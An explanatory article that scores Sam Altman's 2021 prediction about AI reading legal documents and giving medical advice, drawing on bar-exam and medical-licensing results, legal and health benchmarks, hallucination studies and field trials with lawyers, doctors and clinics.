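# Sam Altman's 2021 prediction that AI would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years

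## What Altman predicted in March 2021 and how to score it

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 16 March 2021, about twenty months before ChatGPT came out, he published the essay *Moore's Law for Everything* on his website. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Altman expected artificial intelligence to make most goods and services cheaper at a similar pace, and he proposed a tax on capital so that everyone would share in the gains.

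In the essay's introduction, Altman wrote that within five years "computer programs that can think will read legal documents and give medical ..." Within a decade, he predicted, they would do assembly-line work and perhaps become companions, and in the decades after that they would do almost everything, including scientific discovery. The five-year deadline was 16 March 2026, and evidence from after that date counts only as later evidence.

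Some retellings get the date wrong. James Altucher's *Sam Altman is Crazy* dates both the sentence and the essay to 2016, which would put the forecast's five-year deadline in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A thread on the forum Indie Hackers, *Moore's Law for Everything*, supports the 2021 date. It linked to the essay on 17 March 2021, and a reader there quoted the sentence in full.

Altman led OpenAI, which had unveiled GPT-3 in June 2020. GPT-3 is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that answers questions and writes in ordinary language. OpenAI later built or funded some of the tools that bear on the outcome. It made GPT-4, which took the bar exam, and invested in Harvey, a product for lawyers that runs on top of a language model. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) describes the company's work on tools to help people with their healthcare. If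 Altman's prediction came true, it would therefore be partly a successful forecast and partly a plan carried out. This affects how much foresight to credit him with, but not whether the prediction came true.

### What the sentence leaves open

"Can think" comes with no test. Altman did not say what a program would have to do to qualify.

"Read" is loose as well. It could mean finding the indemnity clause in a contract or explaining to a client why that clause is dangerous. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) name both ends of this range in *CUAD*, a collection of contracts that legal experts labelled for training and testing software. The lower end is "contract analysis", which means going through hundreds of pages to find the relevant clauses and note what they say. The upper end is "counseling", which means working out what a clause implies for a particular client's business and advising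 on what to do about it. Clients go to experienced lawyers for counseling, but most people would say that a junior lawyer who had done only contract analysis had read the contract.

Altman did not say to whom AI would "give medical advice", or who would be responsible if the advice was wrong. The recipient could be a doctor, who then decides what to do, or a parent with a feverish child and nobody else to ask. In a later interview, from about 2022, which Hoffman published as *AI for the Next Era*, Altman said he expected very large companies to grow out of chatbot medical services "where you get great advice". The "you" sounds like a patient, but this was a passing remark made well after the essay, so it cannot settle what he meant in 2021.

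Altman's sentence also contains no numbers apart from the five years, so it gives no probability or count of users. He wrote that programs "will read", not that they would be able to, which suggests actual use by people outside a laboratory. However, use at one law firm and one clinic would satisfy the literal wording.

### Three readings and a grid

Three readings cover most of what a reasonable person could have taken Altman to mean. They were written afterward to score the prediction, and Altman endorsed none of them.

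The prediction is true on the capability reading if programs could do the two tasks usefully by the deadline. It is true on the use reading if professionals or the public routinely used programs for them by then. It is true on the independence reading only if programs did them to a professional standard with no licensed person checking each result. Each task has to be scored separately on each reading, which makes six scores, each needing its own evidence.

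| What had to hold by 16 March 2026 | Capability reading | Use reading | Independence reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read legal documents | Programs could do it usefully | Lawyers or the public routinely used programs for it | Programs did it to a professional standard, and no lawyer checked each result |
| Give medical advice | Programs could do it usefully | Doctors, patients or the public routinely used programs for it | Programs did it to a professional standard, and no clinician checked each result |

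The columns are not strictly ordered by difficulty. Millions of people can use a program that does its job badly, so a pass on use does not guarantee a pass on capability. A program could also work without supervision in a handful of clinics while most doctors and patients never use it.

Altman's essay gives some support to the independence reading, though holding him to it may seem uncharitable. In his sentence the programs do the work, with no mention of lawyers or doctors who use them, and the essay is about an economy in which software takes over much of what people are now paid to do. But supervision is normal in both professions, and when a partner checks a junior associate's memo, nobody concludes that the associate did not read the documents.

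Two prediction-tracking sites have scored the sentence. One called it "largely correct", while Boys Who Cried AI's *Sam Altman* marked it incorrect. The second site used an end date of 2025 and required AI to meet a professional standard without human oversight, which is close to the independence reading. It also counted the absence of assembly-line robots and companions against Altman, although he had allowed ten years for those.

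### What programs could already do in March 2021

On the capability reading, a sceptic can fairly ask whether the prediction was true before Altman made it.

In 2018 LawGeex, a company that sold contract-review software, tested its program against 20 US-trained corporate lawyers on spotting the issues in five non-disclosure agreements, the contracts in which companies promise to keep each other's secrets. The company's own account, *20 Top Lawyers Beaten by Legal AI*, gives average scores of 94% for the program and 85% for the lawyers. The program took 26 seconds and the lawyers took 92 minutes on average. Prism Legal noted when the results came out that these percentages are F-measures rather than simple shares of right answers. An F-measure combines precision P (the share of flagged issues that are real) with recall R (the share of real issues that get flagged), usually as F = 2PR/(P +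 R), so a program can't score well by flagging everything.

The result is narrower than the headline suggests. LawGeex was testing its own product, and *AI Proves to Be the Best Legal Mind for Contract Reviews* (Feldman, 2018) reported that the company had already trained it on thousands of non-disclosure agreements. The lawyers' scores also varied widely. *AI beats average legal mind but not best-performing lawyers*, from Legal Futures, reported that the two best lawyers averaged 95%, a point above the program, while another found only 55% of the issues in one agreement. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who helped choose the issues, noted that the lawyers worked without the usual pressures of practice, which, if anything, probably helped them.

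The software of the time did much worse on more varied contracts. The CUAD collection, which appeared in the same month as Altman's essay, has 510 contracts of 25 types, and the task is to highlight the passages that belong to each of 41 kinds of clause. When Hendrycks and colleagues set their best model to find 80% of the relevant passages, only 44.0% of what it highlighted was relevant (its precision). A lawyer using it would have read more than one irrelevant passage for every relevant one and still missed a fifth of the relevant passages. Its F-measure was about 57%, though the two tasks differ too much for a strict comparison with LawGeex's 94%. When the model was set to find 90% of the relevant passages, precision fell to 17.8%. These results cover only finding clauses, which is a basic part of reading a contract. But models were improving quickly, since a 2018 model had a precision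 of only 8.2% at the 80% setting.

In medicine, the public already had symptom checkers such as Ada, which launched in 2016. *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* (2022) describes how Ada works. The app asks about age, sex and a few existing illnesses, then about the main complaint, and follows up with a series of chatbot-style questions. It then gives the user one to five possible conditions and recommends how urgently to seek care. It uses a Bayesian network, a model that links conditions to symptoms by probabilities. By the time of the paper, 11 million users had completed 23 million assessments.

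It is hard to deny that this was medical advice, but its quality varied between apps. In late 2019, a team led from Ada Health, which makes the Ada app, tested eight such apps on 200 written patient cases. Ada's first three suggestions included the right condition in 70.5% of cases, compared with an average of 82.1% for seven general practitioners. Its advice on urgency was as safe as the doctors', at 97%. Babylon, a British rival, had the right condition in its first three suggestions in only 32.0% of cases, partly because it offered no suggestions for about half of them. *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, a systematic review from 2019, found that most studies rated the checkers as worse than health professionals at judging urgency, or more cautious. In the largest comparison it covered, 23 checkers gave appropriate advice on urgency in 57% of cases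 overall, with individual checkers ranging from 33% to 78%.

GPT-3, by contrast, was not built specifically for law or medicine. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) tested it on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, a test now called MMLU. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%. GPT-3 averaged 43.9%, scoring 47.4% on college medicine and close to guessing on law. MMLU's professional medicine questions come from practice material for the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), the three-step exam that a doctor must pass to practise without supervision. A human candidate at the 95th percentile scores around 87% on that exam. The researchers also trained a smaller model on about 1.6 million summaries of court cases, but it reached only 36.1% on professional law, which suggests that more legal text was not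 an easy fix. GPT-3's confidence was also a poor guide to its accuracy. In some subjects, its average confidence and its accuracy differed by up to 24 percentage points.

In October 2020 Riera, Rousseau and Baudelaire, three employees of the health technology company Nabla, tried GPT-3 on medical tasks. They reported in *Doctor GPT-3* that it could look up the charge for an X-ray in a four-page table of insurance benefits but could not add two charges together. It missed a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that can kill. In a mock counselling session, it told the patient that suicide was a good idea. They judged Ada and Babylon the better option for diagnosis. OpenAI's guidelines at the time listed diagnosis as an "unsupported use" of the model. Five months later, Altman predicted that thinking programs would give medical advice.

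### Why "can think" matters

When Altman published his prediction, software was already reading non-disclosure agreements and apps were telling people whether to see a doctor. The prediction would already have been true if its subject had been just "computer programs."

The words "that can think" can be read to exclude single-purpose programs. Altman's sentence has one subject and two verbs, which suggests that he had the same programs in mind for both jobs. Ada could not read legal documents, and LawGeex's program could not give medical advice. The most workable meaning of "think" is therefore something like generality, where the same program can handle a contract or a description of symptoms in ordinary language. A reader who holds that no program can ever think will mark the prediction false whatever the evidence. In March 2021, the tools that did either job well were narrow, and the general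 one did both badly. Altman was betting that within five years general programs would do both well.

### How much credit a hit would earn

A correct forecast is impressive only if other people doubted it, and there is little record of what people expected in 2021. The Next Web's *Facebook's chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is 'not very good'* (2020) reported that Yann LeCun, who then held that post, wrote in October 2020 that GPT-3 was "not very good" at answering questions. He had read a draft of the Nabla test, so his doubt is not independent of it. He was also criticizing the method, because he thought other approaches produced better results. On the Indie Hackers thread, one reader did not believe that AI would do human work in the coming decades, while another did not find Altman's views that radical.

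The closest measure of expectations at the time is a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher and one of the makers of MMLU, set up in August 2021. Paid forecasters predicted the best MMLU score that any model would reach by the end of June 2022. They expected progress but underestimated it. Their central estimate was 57.1%, and the actual score was 67.5%, above the range they had considered 90% likely. But the contest had no question on legal documents or medical advice, and an average score on multiple-choice questions is a weak proxy for either.

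The Brier score measures this kind of credit. It is the squared difference between a forecaster's probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Altman gave no probability, so this example treats his flat "will" as 95% and compares him with two imaginary forecasters. All the probabilities are illustrative.

| Forecaster | Probability given | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
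|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, taken at 95% | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| Believer | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Doubter | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

If the event happens, Altman beats the believer by only 0.0075 and the doubter by 0.4875, so nearly all his credit for a correct prediction comes from the comparison with the doubter.

The comparison is fair only if everyone is forecasting the same event. The Forecasting Research Institute explains in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that it changed its leaderboard's ranking method because its forecasters had not all answered the same questions. Each reading of Altman's sentence is a different question. A doubter could plausibly have given the independence reading a 30% chance. For the narrow version of the capability reading, anyone who had heard of LawGeex and Ada could have said 99% in March 2021 and scored 0.0001, better than Altman.

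## How AI did on bar exams, medical licensing questions and later benchmarks

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, just under two years after Altman's essay. The company did not build it specifically for law or medicine. That month, researchers reported that it had passed a simulated bar exam and scored above the pass mark on practice questions for the medical licensing exam. GPT-3, the best-known general model when Altman wrote his essay, had scored close to chance on law questions.

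### The bar exam

The Uniform Bar Exam takes 12 hours over two days and is scored out of 400 points: 200 for 200 multiple-choice questions, 120 for six essays and 80 for two performance tests. In each performance test, the candidate writes something like a memo, using a file of documents from an invented case and a small library of legal materials. States set their own pass marks, from 260 to 273.

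GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, did not pass the multiple-choice part of the bar exam in December 2022. Bommarito and Katz (2022), in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, ran 107 practice sittings with different prompts and settings. The best combination got 50.3% right, against 25% for guessing and 68% for the average human candidate. Bommarito and Katz thought a model might pass within 18 months, and one did about three months later.

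In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, first circulated in March 2023, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 all three parts of the exam. It got 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions right, worth 157 points, and earned 84 points on the essays and 56 on the performance tests. Its total of 297 was above every state's pass mark. OpenAI reported a score of 298. ChatGPT, running on the older model, scored 213.

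The multiple-choice result is reliable because the questions have an answer key and another researcher later reran the test and got 75.6%. The written results are weaker evidence. Two of the paper's four authors, a law professor and a licensed attorney, graded them together by comparing GPT-4's answers with good answers that state bars had published. Two of the four came from Casetext, the company behind the legal assistant CoCounsel, so the team had a commercial interest in GPT-4 passing. The team also gave GPT-4 the written questions one subquestion at a time, which helped it.

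The performance tests are the part of the bar exam closest to Altman's "read legal documents", because the papers provided contain everything the candidate needs. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on them. In one, about a client who wanted a marriage annulled, it correctly identified which state's law applied and stated that the court could end the marriage but not divide property outside the state. ChatGPT got both points wrong.

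### The dispute over the 90th percentile

OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% of test takers on the bar exam, and that claim was repeated more widely than the score itself. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) investigated where the claim came from.

The body that writes the bar exam doesn't publish percentiles, so any ranking has to rely on a chart from another source. GPT-4's ranking was likely based on the Illinois exam of February 2019, where a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the bar in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeaters and 284 were taking it for the first time. On the Illinois chart for July, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

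Some July test takers are also repeating the exam, so Martínez estimated the scores of first-time takers alone. Their published average on the multiple-choice part is 143.8. Examiners scale the written parts to match, which gives an average total of about 287.6. He assumed a bell curve around that average and worked out its width from New York's pass mark and pass rate. On that curve, GPT-4's score of 298 was at the 62nd percentile. He then removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark, to compare GPT-4 only with people who could go on to become lawyers.

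Martínez's paper has two percentiles for GPT-4 among candidates who passed, the 48th in the abstract and the 45th in the results. The 45th is correct for GPT-4's score of 298. Martínez estimates that 62% of first-time takers scored below GPT-4 and 31% scored below the pass mark, so the share of successful candidates below GPT-4 is (62 − 31) / (100 − 31), or 45%. A score of 300 would have been at the 48th percentile.

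| GPT-4's estimated percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, Illinois | about 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July takers, Illinois | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time takers | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| First-time takers who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

Katz and Bommarito rejected the criticism. They told Reuters (*Stellar or so-so?*, 2023) that the 90th percentile was if anything a conservative estimate, because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and had compared it with candidates from before the pandemic, which may have set law students back. Neither point addresses the repeat takers, and Martínez is more convincing about GPT-4's rank.

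He also objected to the essay grading. The graders had no official scoring guide and no training as bar examiners, and at first they did not grade blind. But he accepted that GPT-4 had passed in March 2023. Under the score conversion that Katz and colleagues used, its total would have dropped below 270 only if its average grade on the written parts had fallen from 4.2 to below 3.4. The dispute is therefore about how GPT-4 ranked against people. Of the numbers in the table, the 15 in the bottom corner is the most discouraging for Altman's prediction, because writing up an analysis is much closer to a lawyer's work than picking one of four options.

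### Medical licensing questions

In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), Nori, King and colleagues tested GPT-4 on two official sets of practice questions for the US medical licensing exam (USMLE), one of 2,173 questions and one of 376. Candidates need roughly 60% to pass. GPT-4 got 86.65% and 86.70% right with five sample questions and answers in the prompt, and 83.76% and 84.31% without them. (The paper's introduction gives the higher scores as the results without samples, but its tables show they were with samples.) GPT-3.5 scored between 49% and 59%.

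GPT-4 also estimated the chance that its answers were correct much more accurately than GPT-3.5 did, which matters for anyone relying on its advice. When GPT-4's estimate was about 96%, its answer was right 93% of the time. At the same estimate, GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time.

The five researchers worked for OpenAI or its main investor, Microsoft. GPT-4 might have seen the questions in training, so they checked by giving it part of a question and asking for the rest. On a public set of reading questions, it reproduced 17% almost word for word. On the USMLE material, which is behind a paywall, it never matched half the text. This kind of test can detect memorisation but can't rule it out. For the bar exam, Katz and colleagues relied on OpenAI to search its own training data, and OpenAI found none of the questions there.

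About one question in seven in the larger set referred to an image or chart. The version of GPT-4 in the test could not see images, but it still got 70% of those questions right. Some of that is sound reasoning from the patient's history, but some is exam technique that relies on a list of possible answers, which a doctor seeing a real patient does not have. The test also left out the 13 simulated cases in the final step of the USMLE, where the candidate has to manage a patient as the situation changes.

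### Google's medical models

Google instead trained models specifically for medicine. For Med-PaLM, in December 2022, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues left a large general model, Flan-PaLM, unchanged and used a few examples from clinicians to train an extra input that steers its answers. Nori and colleagues report that Med-PaLM scored 67.2% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Singhal's team also had clinicians rate its long answers to ordinary health questions. The clinicians judged 92.6% of the answers to be in line with scientific consensus, compared with 92.9% of answers written by clinicians and 61.9% of those from Flan-PaLM alone.

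Med-PaLM 2 followed in spring 2023. Google started from a newer model, PaLM 2, and retrained it on medical questions and answers. It also had the model write several lines of reasoning, then use them all to produce a final answer. Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5% on MedQA. Physicians also compared its answers with other physicians' answers to 1,066 consumer health questions, and preferred the model's on eight of nine criteria. The exception was inaccurate or irrelevant content.

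OpenAI's general model, GPT-4, did almost as well without any of this. The released version scored 81.4% on the same kind of MedQA questions. Nori and colleagues also tested a version from before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and avoid harmful output, and that version scored 86.1%. If "can think" in Altman's sentence means that one program can handle both law and medicine, GPT-4 fits that description far better than Med-PaLM 2.

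### Legal work before the deadline

The work lawyers do with documents is a better test of the prediction than exams for would-be lawyers. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, published a comparison in February 2025. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) lists the four vendors (Harvey, Thomson Reuters, vLex and Vecflow) and the tasks, which included extracting facts from documents, answering questions about them, summarising them, and editing contracts (redlining). Law firms supplied the documents and questions, and human lawyers did the same tasks to provide a baseline.

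The lawyers outscored the AI tools on two tasks. Intellek's *Legal AI in 2025* gives the lawyers' scores as 79.7% on redlining and 70.1% on research in EDGAR, the US database of company filings. Harvey and the lawyers tied at 80.2% on building a chronology from documents. According to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*, only one tool was tested on the EDGAR task. It scored lower than the lawyers on that task but higher on summarising documents and answering questions about them. Overall, the tools did better than the lawyers on easy cases and worse on complex ones.

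The second study, Vals AI's October 2025 *VLAIR* report on legal research, also included ChatGPT. Three legal products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers answered 200 questions about US law. The lawyers had two weeks and could use anything except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the mark, citing good sources for 40% and presentation for 10%.

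The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialist products, at 80%, but it cited weaker sources. The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question, mostly those that required judgment or a fuller understanding of the context. Participants scored an average of 14 points lower on questions that involved the law of more than one state, though ChatGPT's score stayed about the same.

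Some of the gap comes from the marking. The lawyers wrote short answers of the kind a client might want, and lost points for leaving out parts of the reference answer. Vals AI also had at least one participant as a customer, and it let vendors withdraw before publication. LexisNexis withdrew its product from most of the first study, so the published scores may overstate how well the industry's products perform. Even so, the results are strong evidence that by late 2025 programs could usefully do much of a lawyer's reading.

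### HealthBench and its successor

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, uses 5,000 realistic health conversations instead of multiple-choice questions, and the model has to write the next reply in each. Physicians wrote about 48,000 marking criteria, specific to each conversation, and another model, GPT-4.1, marks the replies. As The Decoder reported in *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another.

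The scores OpenAI reported rose quickly, from 32.0% for GPT-4o, its main model of 2024, to 59.8% for o3 and 67.2% for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. By April 2025, OpenAI's best models were outscoring answers that physicians had written without AI. But doctors don't normally write long chat replies, and grading each conversation against a checklist of roughly ten criteria rewards thoroughness.

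In April 2026, a month after the deadline, OpenAI published a harder test that gave physicians a fairer chance. For *HealthBench Professional*, Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) chose 525 tasks from about 15,000 conversations between clinicians and ChatGPT. They deliberately picked tasks that were difficult for OpenAI's models, and in about a third of them a physician was trying to make the model fail. Physicians in the matching specialty, with unlimited time and web access, scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version for medical professionals.

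Only part of that lead counts toward the prediction. The GPT-5.4 release that others have since used for marking is dated 5 March 2026, eleven days before the deadline, but ChatGPT for Clinicians launched in April, after it. GPT-5.4's lead is also only 4.4 points, and changes in how the test is run can shift scores by a similar amount. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, tested a system sold by their own company, TietAI. Its score rose by about six points when it could see the whole conversation instead of only the last message, and changed by about three when they switched the marking model. The 15-point lead of ChatGPT for Clinicians is harder to attribute to such choices, although OpenAI built the test, the product and the marking model. Cruz and Rey-Blanco reported 62.7 for their system but did not regard its lead over OpenAI's product as decisive.

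In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026), a panel of physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, above answers by other physicians. *InclusionMed* (November 2026), a comparison of 22 models, dropped three tests of medical knowledge because the scores had bunched near the top. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 82.0 on communicating with patients, 63.6 on clinical decisions and 56.3 on medical calculations. The ten best models varied most on safety and ethics, where scores ranged from 21.0 to 62.5.

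### Untidy records and missing questions

Exam writers decide which facts belong in a question, which is already much of a professional's job. *PhysicianBench* (May 2026) gives a model 100 tasks in a simulated health-record system, where it has to find the relevant information itself, decide what to do, carry it out and document it. A task counts as completed only if every step passes. GPT-5.4 completed 27.7% of the tasks, and the newer GPT-5.5 completed 46.3%. When GPT-5.5 attempted each task three times, it succeeded every time on fewer than a third of them. A model that fails one step may still have given good advice, but these results are poor for a system meant to work unsupervised.

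Most tests also don't include an exchange with the person seeking help. *InclusionMed* collected 388 medical benchmarks, of which only 79 involved more than one round of interaction, and none of the five it finally used was mainly about helping patients or the public. The legal tests have the same gap. Vals AI put each research question in a single message, with no follow-up, and told the products which jurisdiction's law to search. A client often doesn't know which state's law applies, and a patient may not mention the most important symptom, but GPT-4 didn't have to ask for missing information on the bar exam or the USMLE questions.

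## What happened in experiments with lawyers, doctors and patients

Several research teams have run experiments in which law students, doctors and members of the public questioned an AI model themselves and then acted on its replies. Such experiments can take a year or more to run and publish, so most used models from 2023 to 2025, which were older than the best available at the deadline.

### Law students with and without AI

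In an early trial, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave 59 law students drafting assignments to do with or without GPT-4. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that the students worked much faster with GPT-4, but that the quality of their work changed little or not at all. The same paper describes an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues (2024) that comes closer to reading legal documents, in which 206 law students worked with complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. Students took 30% less time with no measured loss of quality when AI highlighted passages, but were neither faster nor better when it gave them only a summary.

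Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two newer tools, both from 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Vincent AI, from the legal publisher vLex, uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it searches a legal database and then answers from the documents it finds. The 127 students did six assignments, some with each tool and some with neither. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI* (2025) gives the results from the March 2025 working paper. Both tools improved the quality of the work on four of the six assignments, by about 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent AI. Both also saved time on five of the six, 12% to 28% with o1-preview and 14% to 37% with Vincent AI. Neither tool improved the one piece of transactional work, drafting a non-disclosure agreement.

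Most of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism. The evidence on accuracy was mixed except on one assignment, where o1-preview made students more accurate at analysing a single complaint they were given. That assignment is probably the closest of the six to what Altman predicted.

The 2026 version reports statistically significant productivity gains of 50% to 130% on five tasks. The top of that range is hard to reconcile with the working paper's other numbers. Even if the largest quality gain and the largest time saving came from the same tool on the same task, the combined gain would be about 103% (1.28 / 0.63). The separate figures for quality and time are safer to rely on.

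The researchers also counted hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, such as a court case that does not exist. They found 11 in the work done with o1-preview and 3 in the work done with Vincent AI. vLex's *Ready for Primetime* pointed out that students working without AI produced 4. If everyone finished all six assignments, there were roughly 250 pieces of work in each condition, so the rates for 3 and 4 hallucinations are effectively the same. Two law firms and the two universities' law schools paid for the trial, and OpenAI and vLex provided free access.

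This is good evidence for the capability reading, from a year before the deadline. It is weaker evidence about independence, because a student used the program to produce the finished work. Human revision is not always a safeguard, though. In Schwarcz's more recent research, which he discussed in "Can AI Make Lawyers Better?", an episode of the podcast *AI and the Future of Law*, stronger writers sometimes did worse after using AI to revise, perhaps because they were tired, rushed or too ready to defer to it.

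A randomised trial from July 2026, after the deadline, found larger benefits. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, people reviewed debt cases in which the court could rule against a defendant who had not responded. They were faster and more accurate with an AI assistant built for the task, and the researchers think this may be the first such result for legal work.

### Errors in legal research tools

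Some vendors presented retrieval as the solution to hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three products from the two companies between March and May 2024. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them in advance, so that they could not pick the ones that made the products look bad. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise.

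An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained anything false or cited a source that did not support its claims. An accurate answer had to be both correct and properly cited. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. A fourth evaluator, using only the written criteria, relabelled 48 answers and agreed with the original label 85.4% of the time.

| Product, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
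|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

With 202 questions, each figure has a margin of error of roughly five to seven percentage points. GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, hallucinated more often than any of the three legal tools. But the two Thomson Reuters products declined more questions than GPT-4, and the answers they did give were not significantly more trustworthy.

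Some of the mistakes were basic. Westlaw's product generated a claim that Nebraska's supreme court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which a state court cannot do. When asked about the notable opinions of Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI gave a real case by a different judge.

The vendors' defence depends on a narrower definition of hallucination. One Thomson Reuters executive appeared to use the word only for inventing a case, statute or regulation. LexisNexis, releasing a new version of its product after the test, said it promised "not perfection" but linked citations free of hallucination. By that standard the Wilgarten answer is not a hallucination, because the case exists. Magesh and colleagues argue that a real but irrelevant case is more dangerous than an invented one, since a lawyer has to open and read it to notice the problem.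 Theirs is the better argument for judging Altman's prediction, because a program that reports the opposite of what a court decided has not read the decision in any useful sense.

Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to its main Westlaw product and granted access only after the first results came out. That product hallucinated about twice as often as the other two, partly because its answers were long, averaging 350 words, and longer answers can contain more errors.

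By the deadline these results were almost two years old. The legal products in Vals AI's research test of October 2025 scored about 80% for accuracy, but the questions and marking were different, so the two tests don't form a trend. Retrieval had not eliminated errors. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports that experienced defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from a supplied set of documents, and got invented citations, wrong references and answers that missed legal nuance. A lawyer can use a tool like that and check its answers, but an error in every five or six answers is far from a professional standard when no lawyer is checking.

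### Doctors with GPT-4

GPT-4 barely helped doctors in one well-known trial, even though doctors should be good at checking medical advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which took place in late 2023. Fifty US doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases drawn from real patients, and half of them could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the most likely one and the next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

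Doctors had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), which is consistent with a modest benefit but not a large one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. It scored an estimated 16 points higher than the doctors without it (interval 2 to 30).

Goh and colleagues suspect that the prompts explain why the doctors did not simply take the AI's advice. The researchers had refined their own prompt and entered the full case, while the doctors typed whatever they liked. The doctors may also have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

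The solo score also calls for caution because it comes from three runs through six cases, and clinicians had already chosen and summarised the relevant facts in each case. GPT-4 did help doctors in another trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, which ran from November 2023 to April 2024. In that trial, 92 doctors made open-ended decisions about how to manage a patient, and those with GPT-4 scored higher.

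### An AI adviser in Nairobi's clinics

The doctors in Goh's study had to decide when to consult the model and what to ask it. At Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, a tool called AI Consult gives advice automatically. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year rather than a medical degree. As an officer fills in a patient's record, the tool sends it to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to acknowledge a red warning but can overrule it.

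*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Penda had given AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Doctors from outside Penda then looked for errors in the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, from March, diagnostic errors were 16.0% less common with the tool (interval 6.9% to 24.2%) and treatment errors were 12.7% less common (6.8% to 18.3%). Judging by the published figures, the doctors found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool.

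OpenAI paid for this study, took part in the analysis and selected the 108 doctors who rated the notes. Pairs of doctors who rated the same visit agreed only somewhat better than chance on whether it contained an error. More seriously, the raters saw only the notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can raise the ratings without changing the care. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About three in five patients gave no answer.

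The benefit also required a lot of management. In the first month, before Penda started coaching clinicians and telling them how often they left red warnings unresolved, treatment errors were only 4.3% less common with the tool (−3.0% to 11.1%).

A second trial at Penda measured what happened to the patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult from April to July 2025. They published the results in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* in June 2026. None of them worked at OpenAI. The paper came out after the deadline, but its results describe what the tool did before it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

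Treatment failed for 2.2% of 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of 4,654 in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show a benefit. The adjusted result also points in the opposite direction from the raw difference, which is another reason not to rely on it. The trial could not have reliably detected a small benefit, because the researchers had planned it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%.

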